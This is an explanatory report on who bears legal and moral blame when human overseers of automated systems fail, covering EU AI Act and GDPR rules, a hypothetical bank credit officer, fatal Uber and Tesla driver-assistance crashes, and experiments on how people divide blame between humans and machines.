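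The applicant may never learn her name. In 2023 the same court ruled on a request by a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S to know which employees had looked at his data. It held that people generally have no right to the names of employees who acted on their employer's instructions, unless they need the names to exercise their own rights.

A negligence claim against the officer would be unattractive, since she earns an ordinary wage and the loss is purely financial. If the system had refused the man because of his sex or ethnic origin, he could claim discrimination, but the natural defendant would again be the lender. In 2018, a Finnish tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi for refusing a man credit using a scoring system that counted his sex and native language against him. The tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine.

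So the officer faces little risk from the applicant but more from the bank. The provider's instructions require a person to check the documents before refusing anyone. Article 26 requires the bank to make sure staff follow those instructions, so the bank has put the check in her job description. Her name is on the refusal, and the log shows she spent 40 seconds on it. The bank can give her a formal warning or withhold a bonus, and after another lapse it may try to dismiss her.

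Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that, in cases against providers and deployers, experts could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of oversight decisions. These signs would help show that the organisation had failed to deal with automation bias. But an employer can treat the same time stamps as evidence of misconduct by the overseer.

The officer could reply that she was showing a predictable human bias under a workload the bank had set. This is much harder to prove than the bank's case, which needs only one line of a log. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision rarely shows automation bias, and that rerunning the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. They think the only workable method for now is an expert review of the job's conditions, which means the officer would need a psychologist.

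The logs could help her too. If she and her colleagues averaged 45 seconds per refusal for a year and no manager objected, her 40 seconds look like the bank's normal practice. But the bank controls the logs, so she would need a way to get them.

National employment law decides the outcome. A German employer, for example, normally has to warn an employee before dismissing her for a lapse of this kind. The AI Act does not give her immunity, whereas the UK's planned regime for self-driving cars would protect the person in the driving seat from prosecution for many driving offences. Under Article 26, she can argue that the bank broke the law first by requiring her to check without giving her the time to do it. Nobody knows yet how much weight that argument carries, because no court can apply the article before December 2027.

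### Why a company wants a human signature

A company cannot avoid the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by adding a human overseer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Companies that rely on the contract or consent exception must let people contest the decision and have a human intervene. But if a human makes the decision in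 the first place, Article 22 does not apply. A company can therefore avoid a lot of legal trouble by paying someone to approve the computer's recommendations.

In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

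The most important judgment from the EU Court of Justice is *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. The agency argued that it had made no decision because the final decision was the lender's. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

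Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can be automated under Article 22 even when a responsible person has the power to change it and the companies have complied with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. This seems right, although the court was deciding whether the agency's score counted as a decision, and the German court had told it that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judgment does not specify how often a reviewer has to disagree before her involvement counts.

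How often overseers agree with a system is an imperfect guide to whether they are checking its output. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations 95% of the time. The officers may have been approving whatever appeared on the screen, or the system may usually have been right.

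To defend itself under Article 22 against an applicant the credit officer wrongly refused, the bank has to argue that she really made the decision. It makes the same argument to discipline her. The applicant's lawyer will try to show that she merely approved the system's decision, which is also her best defence against the bank.

Even a reviewer with real authority may not protect applicants much. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A bank could therefore satisfy the formal requirements of Article 22 and still refuse applicants unfairly.

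Companies may have less incentive to add a human if the EU adopts the Commission's November 2025 proposal, which would let them use the GDPR's contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The GDPR proposals were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Banks will need some human reviewers anyway, because the EU's 2023 consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, entitle consumers to request human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

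### The liability directives

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. It covers products, including AI systems, that reach the market after that date. Liability is strict if a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. When the technology makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them.

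The directive makes businesses liable, mainly manufacturers and importers, but not overseers. It also stops a manufacturer from reducing what it owes a victim by arguing that a third party contributed to the harm. In the automated truck example, the injured woman could recover only $300,000 from the maker under several liability. Under the directive, she could claim all her losses from the maker if the driving system was defective. The maker could then try to recover a share from the overseer or the haulage company under national law.

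An overseer who is hurt gets less protection, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation when the overseer's own fault contributed to the injury. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability under the directive, so it does not help the credit officer or the man she refused. It mainly helps people who oversee machines that can physically hurt someone.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts hearing fault-based claims order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Paul Hastings' *European Commission and AI Guidelines on Prohibited Practices* reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

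The withdrawn directive would probably not have changed the loan case. Its preamble excluded harm that results from a human decision when the AI only gave information or advice. The drafters reasoned that claimants needed no special help there, because they could trace the harm to a human act as easily as in a case without AI. They were probably right, and that ease of tracing is why a person who approves an AI system's output is exposed to liability. The withdrawal matters more for systems that act on their own. Where the Product Liability Directive does not apply, claimants must rely on national rules to get evidence about a company's choices, and the overseer's mistake may still be the easiest thing to prove.

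### Is the overseer there to take the blame?

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks that oversight rules do harm even when they don't mention liability. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some left the final decision to an official's discretion, and some required the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of these approaches rely on officials to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly do poorly, and that officials who override an algorithm often make the decision worse.

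If that is true, a rule requiring oversight lets an agency justify adopting a flawed algorithm it ought to reject, by saying that an official will check the results. When someone is harmed, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who had the final say. Green concludes that oversight policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift accountability to frontline staff.

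Human oversight can legitimise a questionable system without making the overseer liable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had consulted COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula was a trade secret, before sentencing him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to keep using the score, provided that it did not determine the sentence and that judges received a written warning about its limitations. The judge's discretion made the score acceptable, but judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings.

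The claim that responsibility moves to frontline staff has less evidence. Green shows why agencies would want to blame officials and how the policies allow it, but he does not count how often officials lose money or jobs as a result. The AI Act is also less vulnerable to his criticism than many of the policies he reviewed, since it fines organisations and requires them to support their overseers. He proposes instead that agencies be made to justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, then submit the plan to public review.

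In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what the human is for. They identify nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, slowing a process down, treating the people it affects with dignity, and keeping a job in human hands. Another is accountability, which includes having someone to hold liable.

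An overseer who has to correct errors needs time, information and the power to say no, whereas one who is there to absorb liability only has to sign. If a rule does not specify the role, a company can choose the cheapest version. Article 14 of the AI Act specifies the first role, since it states that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The credit officer's job description gives her that role too, but two minutes per file is hardly enough for it, and the bank gets her signature whether or not she has checked the file properly.

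### The case for naming someone

The usual reply to Green is that removing the overseer, or leaving her anonymous, would make things worse. When many people contribute to a decision, a victim may find nobody who can explain it, which is known as the problem of many hands. A named overseer can give reasons, and investigators can start with her. If she had real authority, she may deserve some of the blame. If she reported in writing that the workload was impossible, investigators can use that record to identify the manager who ignored her.

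This argument is good as long as the named person has real authority. Otherwise, naming them only makes it quicker to blame the wrong person. The EDPS, which cites Elish's work, warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It wants organisations to look for the underlying causes of a failure, and it says that overseers "should not serve as convenient scapegoats". If a controller misses a critical alert, for example, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage.

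The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says an organisation should write down who is responsible for what, and record and analyse every decision to override the system. It also says overseers should have a maximum workload for each shift and formal authority to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal". For decisions with legal effects, more than one person should review the case independently.

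With those measures in place, the credit officer could have stopped work when the files became unmanageable, and a second reviewer might have opened the letter. The records would also show whether the bank had kept to its own workload limit. But the bank doesn't have to follow the checklist, which is a voluntary self-assessment tool for EU institutions.

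## Who has paid for driver-assistance and self-driving crashes?

The AI Act's oversight duties are untested, but drivers have been overseeing automated cars on public roads for about a decade, and some of those cars have killed people. In the best-known American cases, prosecutors have charged the person in the driver's seat and not the company, but the largest known award of damages is against a company.

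Most of these cars had partial driving automation (Level 2), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must supervise at all times. The exception is the earliest case, in which Uber was testing a car meant to drive itself, with an employee at the wheel in case it failed.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car.

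The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and a driver-facing camera. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
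| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
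| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

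Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. Uber had also decided that the car should not brake hard if braking could only soften a crash and not prevent it.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre repeated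 the scenario on a closed track with a dummy and also found that the standard car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet on which safety drivers logged events, but the tablet recorded no activity at that time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she was reading an Uber messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

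The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but Vasquez did not have to respond instantly. The hard part was being attentive at that moment, on a route Vasquez had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode.

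The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It called the Uber safety driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a system because it rarely fails. She was streaming a television show, which seems worse than complacency. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other safety drivers breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked the videos. It fired nine and retrained the other nine.

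Uber had made a lapse like Vasquez's more likely and more dangerous. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees. Uber then cut this to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

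In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB put Vasquez's failure to monitor the road first. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The French investigators' summary of Flight 447 had a similar order. The NTSB says it does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in suits for damages. But NHPR called Vasquez's inattention "the main cause", which readers could easily take as a finding of blame.

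Prosecutors cleared Uber more than eight months before the NTSB published its full account of the company's safety culture. The county's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the decision to a neighbouring county. In a short letter of March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without explaining why. It recommended that the police investigate further what the driver would or should have seen, as Fortune (2019) also reported.

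Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The court left open whether the conviction would be a felony or, if she completed probation, a misdemeanour. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

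Vasquez broke a clear rule, and following it would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But Uber had more control over the risk than she did, since it could have kept the second employee in the car, left the Volvo's automatic braking on or watched its own videos. Vasquez was in something close to a moral crumple zone in criminal law, because she took all of the punishment for a crash that Uber had helped to cause. She was apparently not in one in civil law, where Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum.

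### Gardena, 2019

Vasquez was an employee with three weeks of training, whereas Kevin Aziz Riad was a limousine driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in his Model S. On 29 December 2019 the car left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Honda.

Stopping for traffic lights was Riad's job in 2019, because Tesla did not start to release that feature for Autopilot until the following year. Autopilot had therefore not exactly malfunctioned. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, but the data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. The car checked that its driver was paying attention by detecting a hand on the wheel, so Riad could pass the check without watching the road.

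California prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported for the Associated Press that he appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in which the driver was using partial driving automation. He faced more than seven years in prison. He pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and in June 2023 a judge gave him two years' probation. He risked four years in prison if he violated it, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash*.

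That December, a judge ordered Riad to pay $23,000 in restitution to the victims' families. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Driver to Pay $23,000 in Restitution for 2019 Los Angeles Crash* (2023), Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles the same week to fix a defective system meant to keep drivers attentive. The recall followed a two-year federal investigation of Autopilot crashes. It suggests that Tesla could have done more about Riad's inattention, though it does not prove that a better system would have saved the two people in Gardena.

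No prosecutor charged Tesla, so Riad was the only one the criminal courts punished, and his sentence was light. Lorena Ochoa, whose spouse died in the crash, told the Associated Press that both Riad and Tesla should face harsher consequences (*As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure*, 2023). The families also sued Tesla and Riad.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The civil case that has come closest to settling how to share the blame arose from a crash eight months before the one in Gardena. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beside the road. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next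 to it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, although Autopilot was still steering. He admitted that he was wrong to let his phone distract him, but testified that he had trusted the technology "too much" because he believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. According to *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025), the victims' lawyers said that even the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to expect more than the system could do. Tesla replied that it tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and McGee had done neither.

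The victims' lawyers also recovered data from the car that helped reconstruct its final moments. Tesla had not produced this data earlier and called the omission an honest mistake. Tesla held this evidence, just as the bank held the logs in the loan example.

McGee settled with the victims separately. The victims offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, but Tesla refused. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

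News reports of the damages are easy to misread. Insurance Journal gives the compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the victims' losses, as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those figures are only Tesla's share. The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's family and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million in total, and the rest of the calculation is as follows:

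- Tesla's 33% of $129 million is about $42.6 million.
- The punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, are $200 million, all against Tesla.
- Tesla therefore owes about $242.6 million.
- McGee's 67% of $129 million is about $86.4 million, but he owes only what he agreed to in his settlement, which is confidential.

The jury assigned McGee twice as much blame as Tesla, but Tesla owes most of the damages. It is hard to call McGee's position a moral crumple zone, because he accepted that he had done wrong, the jury agreed, and Tesla did not avoid liability by blaming him.

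Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

The jury held Tesla liable for its own contribution to the crash. Tesla's slogan is true but does not rebut that finding. The company does not have to pay for every reckless driver, and under Florida's comparative fault rules it does not have to pay McGee's share in this case. The argument against punitive damages is more serious. Tesla said the verdict would harm road safety, and a manufacturer that expects a $200 million penalty after a driver behaves recklessly may hesitate to release features that would save lives overall. But it can also respond by monitoring drivers better or giving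 the feature a more modest name.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla in the federal appeals court. In a brief dated 9 July 2026, they asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The attorneys general argue that the trial court failed to apply a limit in Florida law.

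The effect of that limit depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million share is about $128 million, which would cut its total to roughly $170 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above what the jury awarded, so the limit would change nothing.

The brief also caused a political argument. About three weeks before Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed it, his fundraising committee accepted $25,000 from a political committee linked to the Southern Group, a firm that lobbies for Tesla. Jason Garcia, the journalist who first pointed out the timing, cautioned that the firm has many clients and that nobody can tie the donation to Tesla.

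Florida's legislature has considered a more lasting change. Senate Bill 1616, introduced by the Republican senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in certain circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, but Leek could introduce it again and may become president of the Senate after the 2030 election. Drivers would pay more if a law blocked claims against manufacturers altogether, because victims could then sue only the driver, but limiting punitive damages would not in itself have that effect.

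The appeal was still pending in July 2026. Tesla has been ordered to pay $242.6 million, but until the court rules, that figure is not evidence of what it has paid.

### The 2026 settlements

Tesla has since settled other cases before trial. One arose from the death of Johna Story, 71, who got out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to help direct traffic around an earlier crash caused by sun glare. She was hit at high speed by a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system that, despite its name, still requires the driver to supervise. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the parties settled on undisclosed terms.

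Story's death prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to investigate whether the system copes with glare, dust and fog. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras had poor visibility until immediately before impact. In some similar crashes, it did not alert drivers in time to react. This puts an overseer in a worse position than McGee or Riad, because a driver can trust the system for a reasonable length of time and then get a warning too late to use. An attentive driver would still notice the sun in her own eyes, so the findings do not clear the driver in Arizona, but they make it harder to treat the driver as the only cause.

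In the other settled case, the overseer was also the victim. On 18 February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was driving a Model S on a California freeway when it hit a fire truck at 70 mph, about 12 minutes after Autopilot had come on. He died, and his brother was seriously injured. The lawsuit claimed that Tesla's advertising and statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had led Mendoza Martinez to believe that the car would drive itself. Tesla blamed him for ignoring warnings in the manual and in the car.

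Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and that the family could sue over Musk's statements, including one that a car on Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. Tesla settled in September 2026 as the case headed for trial, again confidentially, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. The judge had decided only that a jury could hear the claims, and the settlement does not prove them. Tesla may have expected to lose, or it may have been unwilling to risk another expensive verdict like the one in Miami, even if the chance was small.

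### Katy, 2026

In the cases so far, the driver's main mistake has been failing to notice what the car was doing. The crash in Katy, a town near Houston, seems different. At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and went through the front wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila and injuring her son-in-law, Justin Barbour.

The driver, 44-year-old Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was on. Within a week, Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued both him and Tesla, claiming the driver-assistance system was defective. Early coverage emphasized the automation. The Next Web's headline, for example, was *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026).

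The NTSB released its preliminary findings on 15 July. Butler had turned on Full Self-Driving, so his statement was accurate, but he then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the car was going over 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. According to *Preliminary NTSB findings* (McClenagan, 2026), these findings agree with those of the local police. The sheriff's office had found no evidence of a mechanical fault, and said that Butler was not intoxicated and was cooperating.

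KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged Butler with manslaughter. No court has convicted him, and the NTSB is still investigating. But if its preliminary findings are correct, blaming the driver seems much fairer here than in the other cases.

On the facts known so far, Butler was not in a moral crumple zone, because he was driving and his own action supplied the speed. An ordinary car can hit a house just as hard if somebody floors the accelerator on a residential street. Without Autopilot, Riad would have had to steer his own car off the freeway, and would have been more likely to see the light. McGee said that he reached for his phone because he trusted the car to brake. In Riad's and McGee's cases, the automation helped to create the inattention that the law then punished.

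Pressing the accelerator does not settle the question by itself, though, because McGee was pressing his too. Tesla emphasized this at trial, and the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. Pressing the pedal shows that the driver had control of the car's speed, but not what the driver believed the rest of the system would do or whether a better design would have prevented the crash.

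In the Katy crash, Butler may have pressed the accelerator because he meant to speed up, or he may have meant to brake and hit the wrong pedal. Nothing published so far supports one explanation over the other. Drivers of ordinary cars sometimes hit the wrong pedal, and the mistake might be easier to make after a system has been working the pedals for you. If Butler made it, the automation could have played some part, and Avila's family could argue that a car with cameras all round it should not accelerate at full power towards a house.

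The finding that the driver overrode the system is easier to trust because the NTSB recovered the data itself. If the claim had come only from Tesla, there would be good reason to hesitate, given what happened to the data in Key Largo. Investigators who relied only on Butler's account might have blamed the software for a crash it probably did not cause. Always suspecting the manufacturer, or always blaming the driver, would have given the wrong answer in one of these two cases.

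### What the public record leaves out

The table separates punishment from compensation. Riad's restitution is in the criminal column because the court ordered it as part of his criminal case.

| Crash | Criminal outcome | Civil outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation; no charge against Uber | Uber settled with the family; amount confidential |
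| Key Largo, 2019 | None reported | Jury awarded $242.6 million against Tesla, which appealed; driver settled for a confidential amount |
| Gardena, 2019 | Driver pleaded no contest to manslaughter, got two years' probation and had to pay $23,000; no charge against Tesla | Families sued Tesla and the driver |
| Arizona highway, 2023 | None reported | Suit against Tesla and the driver settled; terms confidential |
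| California fire truck, 2023 | None reported; driver died | Tesla settled; terms confidential |
| Katy, 2026 | Driver charged with manslaughter | Family is suing Tesla and the driver |

Every criminal charge in the table is against a driver, but six crashes cannot show how often drivers face charges. Reporters covered these cases because somebody died and the technology was new. Riad's prosecution was news because no American prosecutor had brought one like it, although drivers had been crashing on Autopilot for years. Most drivers who cause a minor crash with driver assistance on probably deal with an insurance company and don't go to court.

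The civil cases are even less representative. Tesla had settled many similar lawsuits, or persuaded judges to dismiss them, before the Miami trial. Cases reach a jury when the two sides disagree about what they are worth, as they did over the $60 million offer, so verdicts are a poor guide to the cases that are settled or dismissed. Unlike the Miami jury, two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023 in lawsuits over Autopilot crashes. In both cases the people suing had been in the Tesla, whereas Benavides and Angulo were standing at the roadside and had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. That difference may have influenced the jurors, but three trials are too few to tell.

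Confidential settlements also hide how much the driver paid compared with the company, which is the most relevant figure for judging moral crumple zones. A settlement with "Tesla and the driver" could mean that Tesla paid nearly everything, or that the driver's insurer paid up to its limit and Tesla added little. Even in the Benavides case, the best documented of the six, the jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault, but only he, the victims and their lawyers know how much he paid.

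## Do people blame the human more than the machine, and is that fair?

The Miami jury blamed George McGee more than Tesla, but he had plainly been careless, so the verdict is weak evidence of a general bias against overseers. Psychologists can test for such a bias by changing one detail in a description of a crash and asking different people to judge each version. Their experiments suggest that people tend to blame the human more when both human and machine have failed, but the size of the difference varies enormously. People blame the machine more when it alone made the mistake.

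### When both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments. Almost 5,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. They read about a car that kills a pedestrian. In the relevant versions, the car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to monitor the first and step in. Either could be a human or a machine. With Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the machine drives and the human monitors, whereas with Toyota's Guardian the human drives and the machine can override.

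In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the second driver, and it hardly mattered whether that driver was a person or a computer. In other stories the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both had failed. Here participants blamed the human more than the machine, whether the human was the main driver or the second. The last column shows how many more points of blame the human received than the machine, on a 100-point scale.

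| Study | Participants | Story | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Simple crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Simple crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Crash in a realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Same as Study 4 | 2.6 |

The article's title fits the first two studies better than the last one. Study 5 repeated Study 4 with a more representative sample, and the difference in blame shrank by three quarters. Participants in Study 5 blamed both drivers heavily, giving the machine about 66 points and the human 2.6 points more. With 2,000 people, that gap is unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to decide many trials.

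A comparison within Study 2 is more worrying for overseers, and it comes about as close as anyone has to measuring a moral crumple zone. Participants gave the machine 75.6 points of blame when a fully automated car killed the pedestrian, but 59.5 when the machine made the same mistake in a car with a human monitor. The ratings for "the machine" covered both the car and the company that made it, so adding an overseer who fails could reduce a manufacturer's blame by about 16 points.

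Awad and colleagues inferred that juries would be too lenient with carmakers, and that federal regulators should set the safety standards instead. The Miami jury was not lenient with Tesla, but the participants in these experiments read only a short story, with no lawyers and no company documents.

### Taking over at the last moment

In those stories the monitor failed to act, and participants did not learn whether a real person could have acted in time. Researchers at Delft University of Technology addressed this in a study with 250 participants and five stories about a partially automated car. In each story the car drives itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over, and it crashes when the driver fails to do so. One driver had been paying attention, while the other four had been distracted for seconds or minutes because they were using the entertainment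 system or their minds had wandered.

Participants rated the distracted drivers' awareness about 31 points out of 100 lower than the attentive driver's, and the less aware they thought a driver was, the less able they thought the driver was to take control. But they held the distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than the attentive one. Whether the distracted drivers had chosen to look at a screen or had drifted off made no detectable difference. Participants held the car and its manufacturer far less responsible than the driver.

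Only about 50 people read each story, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the screen and daydreaming stories. Participants also gave similar reasons in both cases, and some may not have noticed the difference. But a study based on the 2018 Uber crash had a similar result. *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that people held the test driver more responsible than the manufacturer, though they still held the manufacturer partly responsible. Members of the public who commented on the crash disagreed about whether a test driver could be expected to stay attentive. Zhai and colleagues varied this in an experiment and found no significant effect on who participants held responsible.

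Avery calls the tendency to blame whoever receives control from a machine "fumble bias". He had 30 Americans eligible for jury service read 16 crash reports in which an AI told the driver to take over. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was, and how long the driver had been in control before the crash. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's) to 100 (definitely the AI's), and the average was 12.5. The average was almost the same when the choice was between the driver and the AI's developers, and rose to only 15.4 when it was between the driver and the company.

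Another 35 people answered much the same way whether the question was about fault, cause, blame or legal liability. They also tended to think that the driver's behaviour superseded any negligence by the AI or its makers. Jurors who held this view would favour manufacturers, but judges are usually harder to convince of it.

These numbers are striking, but they come from very few people. Blaming the driver seems reasonable in the reports where the driver had been in control for half an hour or more. This can't fully explain the results, because the average stayed below 28 for every report, including those where the crash came almost at once. The bigger problem is that no participant read about one human handing over to another. Participants may blame whoever is at the wheel, regardless of who was driving before.

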